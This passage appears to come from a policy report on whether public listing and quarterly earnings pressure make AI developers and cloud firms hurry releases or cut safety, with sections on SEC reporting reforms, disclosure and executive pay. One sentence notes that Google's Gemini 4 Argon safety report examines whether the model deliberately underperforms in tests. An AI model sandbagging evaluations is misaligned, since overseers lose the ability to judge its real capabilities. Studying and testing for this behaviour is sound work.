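Google probably did hurry, but quarterly earnings are a doubtful explanation. Bard was free, so launching it added to costs and brought in no sales. The danger was that people would stop using Google's search engine, and a private owner would have feared that too. The New York Times reported in December 2022, well before the missed forecast, that Google's managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. If investors were punishing the mistake, the fall in the share price could even discourage haste, but they may equally have been worried about Microsoft.

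Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, six days before the quarter ended, but published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. The company called the release experimental and said documentation would follow. Most early users paid nothing extra for the model, so the timing added little to that quarter's revenue. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no separate safety report, arguing the model was not at the frontier. If that was right, the omission mattered less than Google's delay. Still, within a month, a listed company and a private one had both released models without full safety disclosure.

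Google was more cautious in 2026. On 30 September it gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) said there was no timeline for a public release, and AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described Argon as Google's most powerful model. Google had good commercial reasons to move faster. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) noted a long gap at the top of its range, and Alphabet's shares had fallen after its second-quarter results.

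The announcement came on the last day of Alphabet's third quarter, but giving a few partners access that day could add almost nothing to the quarter's revenue. The announcement did give executives some progress to describe on the next earnings call. The earlier months of delay are weaker evidence of caution because they may have had technical causes.

Dragan and Popa (2026) set out Google's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October. Google's safety report from the same month, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), covers testing by outside experts and the possibility that the model deliberately underperforms in tests. Google again published safety documents after the model was first used, but this time the first users were selected partners. Google did not slow down for long, as *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced another model on 28 October and described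 it as the company's strongest.

Other listed firms have held products back. In June 2024, five days before the planned launch, Microsoft postponed Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves pictures of the user's screen. Security researchers had warned that intruders could read the stored data. The launch was due 12 days before the end of Microsoft's financial year, when earnings pressure should be high. But the warnings were public, so going ahead would have been embarrassing, whereas Microsoft could more easily have ignored a fault that only its own testers knew about.

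Amazon demonstrated a chatbot version of its Alexa voice assistant in September 2023 but did not start releasing it until 2025. The delay was reportedly due to unreliable answers, which would have driven customers away, so waiting protected Amazon at least as much as anyone else.

Official launch dates can also make a company look more patient than it is. Labels such as "preview", which Microsoft gave Perception, or "experimental", which Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, let customers use a product before the company has finished its usual checks.

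### Hurried testing at OpenAI

OpenAI has no consensus forecast to meet, but reports of rushed testing there are at least as serious as those about Google. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful but denied cutting corners. It released the model one day before Google's annual developer conference.

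In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers sometimes had only days to examine OpenAI's new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is plausible for routine checks, but one tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources. Without equivalent figures for Google, they can't show which company tested less. They are good evidence, though, that a company can be in a great hurry without being publicly listed.

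### Nvidia's yearly schedule

Nvidia has no private competitor of similar size, so studying how it responds to a faulty product is more informative than comparing it with another firm. On an earnings call in May 2024, Jensen Huang told investors that Nvidia was on a "one-year rhythm" for new chips. Major designs had previously come about two years apart. A shorter schedule does not necessarily mean less testing if design teams work on successive chips in parallel, but it makes any delay more obvious to investors and to the hyperscalers that plan data centres around the next chip.

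Nvidia found a fault in its new Blackwell design that made too many of the finished chips unusable. In August 2024 it said it had changed the mask, the template for printing circuits onto silicon, and would increase production in the quarter ending January 2025. Press reports said the delay could last three months or more. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 6% the day after the announcement, even though its results had beaten analysts' consensus forecast.

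Nvidia therefore accepted a delay that investors appeared to dislike. However, the fault meant Nvidia had to pay for chips it could not sell, and it could keep selling its older Hopper chips during the delay.

Nvidia's handling of Blackwell doesn't show what it would do about a security fault, because the incentives would be different. If a chip worked normally but let one cloud customer read another's data, Nvidia could sell every unit on time. Fixing the fault first might take as long as the Blackwell fix did, and much of the benefit would go to the cloud companies' customers.

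### Anthropic's delay after listing

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it had postponed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if safety progress was too slow. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the delay in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also said that the company was holding back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

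Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment (making models behave as intended), security and monitoring. More than 100 others, including senior leaders, were to follow from the teams that build models. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days as a rule for the industry.

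Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so a listed company can delay a model without investors punishing it. But this was only its seventh day of trading, when prices can swing widely. Nolan also described unconfirmed rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may have attracted some buyers.

Delaying training is a weak test of earnings pressure because an untrained model would earn nothing for months anyway. The delay could raise current profit if Anthropic rents less computing power or uses the spare capacity to serve customers. Withholding a finished model gives up sales immediately, so it is better evidence that Anthropic will put safety ahead of this quarter's revenue, though outsiders can't tell how much revenue it gave up.

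The timing also complicates the comparison. Training was due to start in November, so Anthropic's managers may have decided to delay it while the company was still private. Anthropic had also not been listed long enough to go through a full quarterly cycle.

Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion, so it faced less of the pressure that Stein expects at firms that need to issue shares. A similar delay a few weeks before the listing would have been more surprising.

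### What safety scores can show

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI developers using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, and the index converts their grades into a score from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The risk-assessment grade is most relevant to hurried releases because it covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside testing before launch.

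| Developer | Ownership at the cut-off | Overall score | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Private | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Listed parent | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | Listed | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Listed | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Listed parent | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | Counted as private; parent SpaceX listed in June | 0.65 | D− |
| DeepSeek | Private | 0.47 | F |
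| Mistral | Private | 0.33 | F |

The five private developers average 1.28 and the four listed ones 1.27, but this near-tie depends on counting xAI as private. If xAI counts as listed, the private average rises to 1.44 and the listed average falls to 1.15.

Scores vary so much within each group that the averages would have to differ by about 1.4 points, more than a full letter grade, to be statistically significant. The index could therefore miss a large effect of listing. The companies are also not a random sample, and the index does not cover Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia.

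Grade changes since the previous edition, in December 2025, do not favour private ownership either. Grades fell for three of the four private developers with an earlier grade and for one of the four listed developers, Z.ai, which had joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January.

The grades partly reflect how much a company discloses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. All four scored below 1, and three were private. In Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, says the top three might do well because they are rich and have been working on AI the longest.

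The four highest-scoring developers have all weakened promises to pause development unilaterally if their models become too dangerous. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, told Krishan that Anthropic would now consider some pauses only if competitors did the same, and that OpenAI had added similar conditions. Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped their commitments entirely. The two listed companies thus retreated further, as the theory predicts, but the two private ones also weakened their promises.

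### Rival explanations for hurried releases

Competition fits these cases better than the earnings calendar does. Google announced Bard a day before Microsoft's event, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o a day before Google's. Anthropic and OpenAI made their promises to pause conditional on what rivals do. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead, whether listed or private, would lose about half of it by waiting six weeks.

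The stock market can add to this pressure, because investors may sell a company's shares as soon as it appears to fall behind. A private company would lose the same customers, but its value would not drop that day. The evidence from Google cannot separate the two effects.

Competition can also improve safety. Amodei argues that some recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that when they tell the companies they turned down, as he asks them to, those companies take more interest in the same practices. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has a stake in this argument, but he also accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". The index's reviewers saw more of that race than of competition improving safety. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in comments published by the Future of Life Institute that "the capabilities race has become more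 extreme".

Investors in private companies also set deadlines. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The condition concerned OpenAI's legal form rather than its products, but the $20 billion at stake was about 100 times the pre-tax profit Microsoft needs to earn two cents a share. A private company that needs that much money may also want an impressive new model to show investors before each funding round.

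Preparing for a listing could have a similar effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, a month after news of its confidential filing. However, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit an earlier preview to trusted partners while the government assessed the model. The government had also asked Anthropic to restrict two models. These requests therefore determined part of the timing, and Google may have expected one when it limited access to Argon. Preparing for a listing is unlikely to explain the hurried GPT-4o tests, which took place two years before OpenAI filed.

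Alphabet and Meta are unusual among listed companies because their founders control most of the votes and can resist other shareholders. If quarterly pressure strongly affects release timing, the effect may be easier to find at listed companies without founder control.

The listings of 2026 allow a better test. Anthropic and SpaceX went public while OpenAI stayed private, so researchers could use a difference-in-differences analysis to compare changes in how many days outside testers get before each release. If the average fell from 30 days to 20 at the newly listed companies and from 30 to 25 at OpenAI, the estimated effect of listing would be a loss of five days. Three companies are too few to rule out coincidence, and the comparison will end if OpenAI lists in 2027 as expected. Researchers would also need public data on testing times from before and after the listings.

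## Evidence on reporting and disclosure reforms

Regulators could ask listed companies for profit figures less often, in the hope that managers will think further ahead, or ask them for safety information, so that investors notice when a company cuts corners. The US is considering the first change. The evidence for the second is stronger, though it comes from mines.

### The half-yearly reporting proposal

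On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, in place of three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. They would still file an annual report. Companies of any size that now file Form 10-Q could switch, including Microsoft, Nvidia and CoreWeave. The proposal would not affect TSMC or other foreign companies that do not file Form 10-Q.

A company would choose between quarterly and semiannual reporting by ticking a box on its annual report, and the choice would bind it for the coming year. According to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*, a company returning to quarterly reports would have to publish figures for the previous year's quarters. Its auditor might have to review those figures first, which should discourage companies from switching back and forth.

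Form 10-S would cover the same subjects as Form 10-Q, including profits, lawsuits and changes in the risks a company faces, and an auditor would still review the accounts. Companies would still have to announce certain major events promptly on Form 8-K. They could also keep publishing quarterly earnings and holding calls with analysts. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) calls companies that would do this "hybrid reporters".

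Hybrid reporting could be worse for safety than either fully quarterly or fully semiannual reporting. Companies would still announce earnings every quarter, which puts managers under pressure, but they would publish the updates on lawsuits, risks and internal controls now in Form 10-Q half as often.

### Would half-yearly reports reduce short-termism?

Supporters argue that fewer reports would save money, give companies more choice and encourage managers to plan for the long term. Goodwin's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a law firm's summary of the public comments, reports that they expect the greatest benefit at young and research-intensive companies, whose progress does not show up in quarterly results. The SEC estimates that one Form 10-S would cost a company about $132,000 a year, compared with $330,000 for three Forms 10-Q. The saving of about $198,000 could matter to a small company,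 but Microsoft took in that much revenue every 17 seconds in its September 2026 quarter.

The SEC accepts that frequent reporting can encourage managers to focus too much on the short term, but it doubts that less frequent reporting would change decisions meant to produce results in five or ten years. It adds that executive pay and earnings guidance may matter more than the reporting cycle.

Studies of earlier rule changes disagree. Investment fell in the US after 1950 but not in the UK after 2007. Singapore once required quarterly reports only from companies above a certain market value, and a 2019 study by Peter Kajüter and co-authors compared companies on either side of that threshold. This comparison is more convincing than one between firms just above and just below an earnings forecast, because a company cannot easily choose its market value. The study found that quarterly reporting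 reduced the value of small firms by about 5%, but found no sign that it made them invest less in the long term. The cost of preparing the reports may explain much of the loss.

*Economic Analysis of the SEC's Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting* (Alquist and Lewis, 2026) makes a more basic objection: the pressure comes from earnings announcements, guidance and analysts' forecasts, not from Form 10-Q. Among larger companies, more than 90% of periodic filings come with an earnings release, and most companies that chose Form 10-S would probably still publish one each quarter. Alquist and Lewis wrote the paper for the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds and other investors who want frequent information, but their argument fits the evidence from firms that narrowly met forecasts, because those firms were responding to a forecast.

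### Investors' objections

The main objection to less frequent reporting is that investors would wait longer for reliable information, and that professionals with other sources would gain an advantage over everyone else. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) describes quarterly reports as a "reality check" on share prices. Accountants warned that mistakes could go unnoticed for longer, because auditors would review the accounts less often.

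Alquist and Lewis also dispute the SEC's estimate of $394 million in yearly benefits and $159 million in yearly costs, which assumes that 20% of companies switch. The 20% comes from a survey of 183 companies, but only about 9% of UK companies stopped quarterly reporting when they were allowed to. At 9%, the yearly net benefit would fall from $235 million to about $106 million. The SEC's estimate also leaves out any effect on the return that investors demand. Alquist and Lewis calculate that shareholders would lose between $94 billion and $177 billion if that return rose by 0.05 percentage points. The 0.05 is an assumption, so the result shows how sensitive the calculation is to the return but doesn't predict a loss of that size.

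Companies could also choose half-yearly reporting when they expect bad news. A cloud company that discovered a serious breach near the end of its financial year could file less often the following year, when investors would most want to know about lawsuits and lost customers. The duty to announce major events would limit this, but only for events the company judged important to investors.

Investors may still judge companies every quarter even if they report only half-yearly. Salman Arif and Emmanuel De George found in 2020 that these companies' share prices react almost twice as strongly to the results of leading US companies in periods when they publish no results of their own. An AI cloud company that reported only in February and August might therefore see its shares rise or fall with Nvidia's results in May and November, regardless of how its own business was doing.

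MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* cites an Ohio State University professor's count, which found that 99.5% of more than 170,000 original letters from the public opposed the plan as of 8 August. Letters are a poor guide to general opinion, because people who feel strongly are more likely to write, and many of these followed templates. A survey by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, is more informative. It received over 2,500 responses in January 2026, before the SEC published its plan, and 62% opposed replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones. Only 32% expected companies to keep reporting quarterly if they had a choice, so respondents were much more pessimistic about this than the SEC.

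The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, replied that many critics had misunderstood the plan, which would let companies choose whether to report quarterly, not abolish quarterly reports (Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026)). His description of the plan is accurate, but it does not address the concern that companies would choose what suits their managers.

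The plan was still a proposal on 24 November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presented four professors' criticism of it. If the SEC adopts it before the end of 2026, companies whose financial year ends in December could first choose Form 10-S in early 2027, according to Debevoise's *Breaking the Quarterly Cycle* (2026). Microsoft, whose financial year ends in June, would probably have to wait until summer 2027.

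### Why large AI firms might keep reporting quarterly

Selling bonds often gives companies a practical reason to keep reporting quarterly. The banks handling the sale usually ask the company's auditor for a comfort letter, which confirms that the auditor knows of no serious deterioration since the last accounts. Auditors can generally give this assurance only within 134 days of the end of the last period they audited or reviewed. If a company reported half-yearly and its year ended in December, its June figures would support a comfort letter until 11 November. It would then have no usable figures until its auditor finished the annual accounts, probably in February. A second gap would run from mid-May to the half-year results in August.

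ION Analytics quotes an adviser who says that most of the 500 largest US companies raise debt almost every year. Gaps in quarterly reporting would be especially awkward for Oracle and the AI clouds, which borrow to build data centres. They could pay an auditor to review the missing quarters, but that would use up part of the saving from reporting less often. Many loan agreements also require quarterly figures, so accounting staff would still do much of the same work.

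It is easier to imagine hyperscalers giving up quarterly reports, since most can pay for much of their building from their own cash. But investors who are nervous about AI spending would probably take the missing reports as bad news. Managers and directors could also have fewer chances to sell shares, because companies often let them trade only for a short time after results come out.

### Ending guidance is a different reform

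In 2018 the investor Warren Buffett and Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, urged companies to stop issuing quarterly earnings-per-share forecasts, known as guidance, but to keep publishing quarterly reports. Companies can do this without a rule change because guidance is voluntary.

Guidance helps set the target a company is later judged against, as Microsoft's did in July. Without it, analysts would still publish forecasts, but they would probably disagree more. Investors can infer little from a result one cent below the average of widely scattered forecasts, but a one-cent miss of a target the company helped set suggests that something has gone wrong. Ending guidance might therefore reduce the penalty for a narrow miss. Half-yearly filing would not do so if the company still announced quarterly earnings.

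There is little evidence that ending quarterly guidance makes companies more patient. Joel Houston, Baruch Lev and Jennifer Tucker found in 2010 that US companies that stopped giving it did not invest more afterwards. Analysts' forecasts for these companies became more varied, and fewer analysts followed them. Many had stopped because their results were poor, so they are weak evidence of what a healthy company would do. Having fewer analysts could also reduce scrutiny of safety.

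To relieve pressure on how it allocates chips, Microsoft would have to stop forecasting Azure's growth for the next quarter, perhaps giving a range for the year instead. Changing only the rules on earnings-per-share forecasts would not relieve that pressure, because Microsoft already gives no direct forecast of earnings per share.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Three months later Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform that also required listed mine owners to put their safety records, including serious violations, proposed fines and deaths, in their financial reports. Owners must also announce within four business days when an inspector orders workers out of a mine because of imminent danger.

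Anyone could already look up most of these records on a government website, so the law changed where the information appeared far more than what the public could find out. This made an unusual experiment possible. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners did not. At the mines covered by the rule, citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines.

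Labour productivity also fell, by about 0.9%. A mine that produced $100 million of coal a year would produce about $900,000 less with the same hours of work. The drop makes it more likely that owners changed how their mines operated, for example by slowing production or spending more time on precautions, rather than just reporting fewer injuries. It also means that the improvement involved a loss of output that owners had not been willing to accept when the same records were only on the government's website.

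Christensen and colleagues think the stock market partly caused the change. Investors who had never searched a mining database now saw the violations in a document they already read, and managers knew this. Concern for the share price can lead managers to cut safety when nobody can see the cut, but it can have the opposite effect when investors can see it.

The Upper Big Branch explosion could have caused part of the improvement if listed owners reacted to it more strongly than private ones. The mine belonged to a listed company, Massey Energy, so investors may have started asking other listed owners about safety before the law took effect. Still, the fall in both citations and injuries is better evidence for safety disclosure than any available for half-yearly reporting.

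The mine records were useful partly because federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and write the citations themselves, so an owner cannot improve the figures by looking less hard for problems. AI infrastructure has no comparable inspections, and nobody makes regular visits to check how a cloud company vets its customers.

The two reforms also conflict. Mine owners include safety records in every periodic report, so an owner that chose Form 10-S would publish them twice a year instead of four times.

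### Reports of cyber incidents

The SEC's rule on cyber incidents, which took effect in December 2023, is more relevant to the AI industry. Companies must report an incident on Form 8-K within four business days of determining that it is material, and their annual reports must explain how they manage cyber risks and which directors oversee them.

Microsoft was one of the first to use the new form. In January 2024, a week after detecting an intrusion, it announced that Russian state hackers had read the emails of some of its senior leaders. It said the incident had not had a material effect on its operations. The rule, or fear of breaking it, seems to have encouraged Microsoft to disclose the incident before it had decided how serious the financial consequences were.

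Other companies did the same, and in May 2024 an SEC official asked them to report such cases under a different heading of the form. The official argued that investors would struggle to tell which incidents were material if companies reported every incident as though it were. Fear of liability can therefore lead companies to file too many reports as well as too few.

Some companies also describe breaches too vaguely. In October 2024, four technology companies agreed to pay the SEC almost $7 million in total for misleading investors about intrusions linked to the SolarWinds attack. One, Unisys, had described the risk of a breach as hypothetical even though it knew of two. The companies made these statements before the new rule, but the cases show why someone needs to check the reports that companies are required to make.

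The rule has given investors quicker and more uniform notices. It is unclear whether the rule has prevented any breaches, and this would be hard to determine because better reporting makes breaches look more common. Researchers can compare a mining company's injury reports with inspectors' citations, but they have no equivalent second measure for breaches.

### What AI infrastructure firms could disclose

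A useful disclosure would cover decisions that outsiders cannot currently see. The table outlines one possible version and the most obvious way to game each set of figures.

| Subject | What the firm would publish | How it could game the figures | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer vetting | Large applications refused, and those approved over the objections of vetting staff; average approval time, with the last two weeks of each quarter shown separately | Count junk applications as refusals | Count only applications above a set amount of computing power |
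| Suspended accounts | Accounts suspended for misuse, and the time from first warning to suspension | Suspend many tiny accounts and spare the big ones | Show large customers separately |
| Incidents | Serious misuse and security failures, graded by harm to anyone, and who discovered them | Grade serious cases as minor, or avoid looking for them | Have an outside auditor grade a sample |
| Computing power for safety | Chip-hours spent on safety testing, safety research and outside researchers, as a share of all chip-hours | Relabel ordinary quality checks as safety tests | Fix the definitions and let auditors inspect usage logs |

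Refusals are the hardest of these to interpret. A firm that refuses 1% of large customers may have weaker checks than one that refuses 5%, or its reputation for strictness may deter suspicious buyers from applying. Auditors could find out by submitting disguised applications, such as one from a new company with a hidden owner in a restricted country. If the firm caught 18 out of 20, its true success rate would probably lie between 68% and 99%. That range is wide, but unlike a count of refusals, the test measures whether the checks work.

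Figures for computing power are the easiest to inflate. Suppose a company uses 100 million chip-hours in a year, including 1 million to test models for dangerous abilities. If it relabels 2 million hours of routine quality checks as safety tests, the share it reports for safety testing rises from 1% to 3% without any additional testing. A large share can also reflect inefficient testing. Investors would learn more from the trend at one company, under fixed definitions, than from a ranking of several companies.

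Companies should report annual totals, except for approval times, which need quarterly detail. A quarterly safety figure could become another target, and staff might rush to close cases or run quick tests before the quarter ended.

### Secrecy and legal liability

Companies would object that such figures help rivals and criminals. A smuggler who knew which applications trigger a closer check would write ones that just avoid it, and a description of an unrepaired flaw would invite attacks. Most of the proposed figures avoid this problem because they describe results, not methods. A company could give the details to a regulator in private and disclose an incident publicly once it had fixed the fault. For a small AI cloud with three large customers, even a count could reveal which customer it had suspended, so it might have to publish a range or combine several years.

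Legal risk is harder to deal with, because a company that reports a failure gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Under US rules, that risk already depends partly on how a company submits information. Deloitte notes that companies usually "furnish" earnings releases to the SEC instead of "filing" them, mainly to limit their liability. If companies could furnish safety figures too, they might be franker, but they would also face less liability for careless reporting. One compromise would be to impose full liability for counts, such as the number of suspended accounts, and protect honest estimates of things like the harm an incident caused.

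Liability can also discourage a company from looking for problems. If it must report every case of misuse it finds, it can save money and report fewer cases by employing fewer investigators. Disguised applications and outside audits would reduce that temptation by exposing companies that had stopped looking.

### Harms that investors do not bear

Securities law mostly requires companies to disclose information that is material to investors. Suppose criminals used rented servers to steal $50 million from the public. Repaying the whole sum would cost Microsoft less than one cent a share, and if it had to repay nothing, investors might not care. The same sum would be half a year's revenue for an AI cloud with annual sales of $100 million. A materiality test therefore requires the least disclosure of such harms from the companies that supply the most computing power.

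The mine-safety law avoided this problem because Congress listed the items that owners had to report, whether or not they mattered to investors. The SEC would have difficulty doing the same on its own authority. In 2026 it proposed to withdraw its climate-disclosure rules, arguing that they exceeded the powers Congress had given it, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Comment Deadline for Proposal to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules*. SBA Office of Advocacy's *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) says that existing materiality-based standards may already cover some of the information. Opponents of a safety disclosure rule could make the same argument, although those standards would miss most harm to outsiders. A lasting rule would probably need an act of Congress.

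California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish their safety frameworks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. It applies to both private and listed developers.

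The California law, though, covers Google or Microsoft when they develop such a model but not when they rent servers to someone else, so it does not require any figures on customer vetting. Incident reports go to a state office, and the public is due to receive only anonymous summaries. Investors could not use those summaries to compare companies, whereas the effect Christensen and colleagues found depended on investors noticing the records of particular owners.

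### Shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholders can also ask for information directly. SEC Rule 14a-8 lets those who own enough shares put a proposal to a vote at the company's annual meeting. Most such votes are not binding, but a large minority in favor can embarrass a board into acting.

Recent shareholder proposals on AI at big technology companies have mostly concerned misinformation and the data used to train models. More than a third of the votes at Microsoft's December 2024 meeting supported a request for a report on the risks of how the company obtains training data. Apple's shareholders rejected a similar request in February 2025. Shareholders could use the same kind of proposal to ask about customer vetting or computing power for safety tests, and could request figures that do not meet the materiality test.

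This route may soon become harder to use. SEC staff used to tell companies whether they would object if a company excluded a shareholder proposal. They paused most of these replies in November 2025 and ended them permanently in August 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *SEC makes shareholder proposal no-action pause permanent*. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* predicts that the permanent end will make little difference to the risks companies face when they exclude a proposal in 2027.

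On 16 September, the SEC went further and proposed to abolish the shareholder proposal rule (WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026)). Disputes would then fall under the law of the state where each company is incorporated, as Ballotpedia explains. Atkins's office argues that the states should regulate the matter and that the federal rule exceeds the SEC's authority. Under the proposal, shareholders might be able to demand a vote on vetting at one cloud company but not at its competitor.

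## Evidence on executive pay, ownership and board duties

With better disclosure, investors can see what managers did, but managers still decide how to allocate chips and which customers to refuse. How managers are paid, who can remove them and what directors must oversee by law may all affect those decisions.

### Pay and vesting dates

Executives usually can't sell the shares their company awards them until the shares vest, some years later. A chief executive who is about to sell has a personal reason to want a high share price that quarter. In Stein's model, this raises the weight the manager gives to the current share price.

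*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) used the value of shares and options due to vest in each quarter, rather than comparing executives who sold with those who didn't. That comparison would be misleading because an executive who expects bad news may both sell shares and cut investment. Boards had mostly set the vesting dates several years earlier, when they could hardly have known the firm's prospects for a particular quarter.

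When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more in shares in the same quarter, or 16% of average share sales. Growth in research spending and net capital expenditure fell by an annualised 0.2% of total assets, or 11% of the average investment rate. For a firm with $1 billion of assets, that is about $2 million. Companies were also more likely in those quarters to issue optimistic guidance and to beat the consensus forecast narrowly, but no more likely to beat it by a wide margin. Chief executives made most of their sales shortly after the optimistic guidance.

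The result held for awards made at least two years earlier, which makes it less likely that boards had scheduled vesting for quarters with few good projects. Costs relative to sales did not improve, although one might expect them to if managers were cutting wasteful projects. Edmans (2019) accepts in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that it is difficult to show that such cuts destroy long-run value. That follow-up study found poorer long-run returns after share buybacks and takeovers that coincided with more vesting.

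The evidence is weaker for safety at hyperscalers. The link between vesting and investment was generally weaker at larger firms. Operating expenses, which would include most security and vetting staff, did not fall relative to sales, but a cut to a small safety team would not be noticeable in that figure.

Longer-term executive pay may help. Edmans and colleagues cite research by Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal, who studied close votes on shareholder proposals for such pay and found that passing the proposals improved long-run performance. Managers have less control over the result of a close vote than over whether the company narrowly meets a forecast.

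At Microsoft, half of the share awards for top executives other than Nadella vest on fixed dates over four years. If the yearly awards stay the same size, five eighths of the shares that vest on these dates each year do so in August, three eighths in February and none in the other two quarters. Spreading the dates evenly would remove the peaks. Requiring executives to keep their shares for several years after they leave would do more, because they would lose money if a weakness came to light during that time.

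### Microsoft's security bonus

In May 2024, after the official review of the 2023 intrusion, Microsoft said it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress in security. Its proxy statements, which listed companies send to shareholders before annual meetings, show the results for Nadella.

| Nadella's cash bonus | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial score (70% of the bonus) | 138.08% | 117.00% |
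| Operational score (30% of the bonus) | 151.67% | 151.67% |
| Security score (one third of the operational score) | No such category | 140% |
| Bonus under the formula | $10.7m | $9.6m |
| Bonus paid | $5.2m | $9.6m |

According to Microsoft's 2024 proxy statement, the bonus formula gave chief executive Satya Nadella 42% more than his target bonus in the same year that the Cyber Safety Review Board called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft's board halved the bonus only because Nadella asked it to. He gave up about $5.5 million, compared with a target share award of $50 million. The other four executives in the statement received their full bonuses, including Brad Smith, who had accepted responsibility for every issue in the Review Board's report.

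Security became a separate category the following year. Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement gives Nadella 140% out of a possible 200% for security, the lowest of his three operational scores but still well above target. With the new category, his total operational score was the same as the year before. The directors justified the security score by citing the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security, cooperation with governments and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. Much of this measures effort, and a company can work hard on security and still miss a serious flaw.

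The tenth of Nadella's bonus tied to security was significant compared with the reward for profit. His target bonus was $7.5 million, and operating income determined 35% of it. The payout on that part rose from 100% to 200% of target as operating income rose from $122.75 billion to $138.70 billion. An extra $100 million of operating income therefore added about $16,000 to the bonus, while ten more points for security added $75,000. If spending $100 million on security had raised the score by ten points, Nadella would have received a larger bonus.

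Share awards outweigh both. The number of shares Nadella receives depends on revenue growth and on how Microsoft's share returns compare with the market's. Azure's growth has a 35% weight. At target, it determines $17.5 million of the award, 23 times the $750,000 that depends on security. A 1% rise in the share price adds $500,000 to a $50 million award.

In *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'*, Constantin (2026) reported that Nadella's pay for the year to June 2026 fell by about 6% to $90.6 million, and that weaker Xbox revenue had reduced the cash bonus. Shareholders have shown little desire for a tougher scheme, with about 92% of votes at the 2025 meeting approving executive pay (Microsoft, 2025).

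Linking executive pay to harm outside the company can reduce that harm. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor found in 2019 that large US companies reduced emissions after they tied executive pay to social and environmental goals. But a poorly chosen measure can reward executives despite a serious failure. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, paid safety bonuses for 2010, the year an explosion on the rig killed 11 people, because its count of incidents had otherwise been good. A cloud company that based bonuses on the number of security incidents could similarly reward executives for a year with few incidents, even if one was disastrous.

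### The proposal to disclose less about pay

US rules typically require companies to report the pay of at least five executives, which is how outsiders know that Smith received a full bonus in 2024. On 13 November 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed reducing this in most cases to the chief executive and the finance chief. Microsoft could then stop reporting pay for Smith and for Judson Althoff, who runs its commercial business. Investors would find it harder to tell whether a company rewards its head of sales for growth alone.

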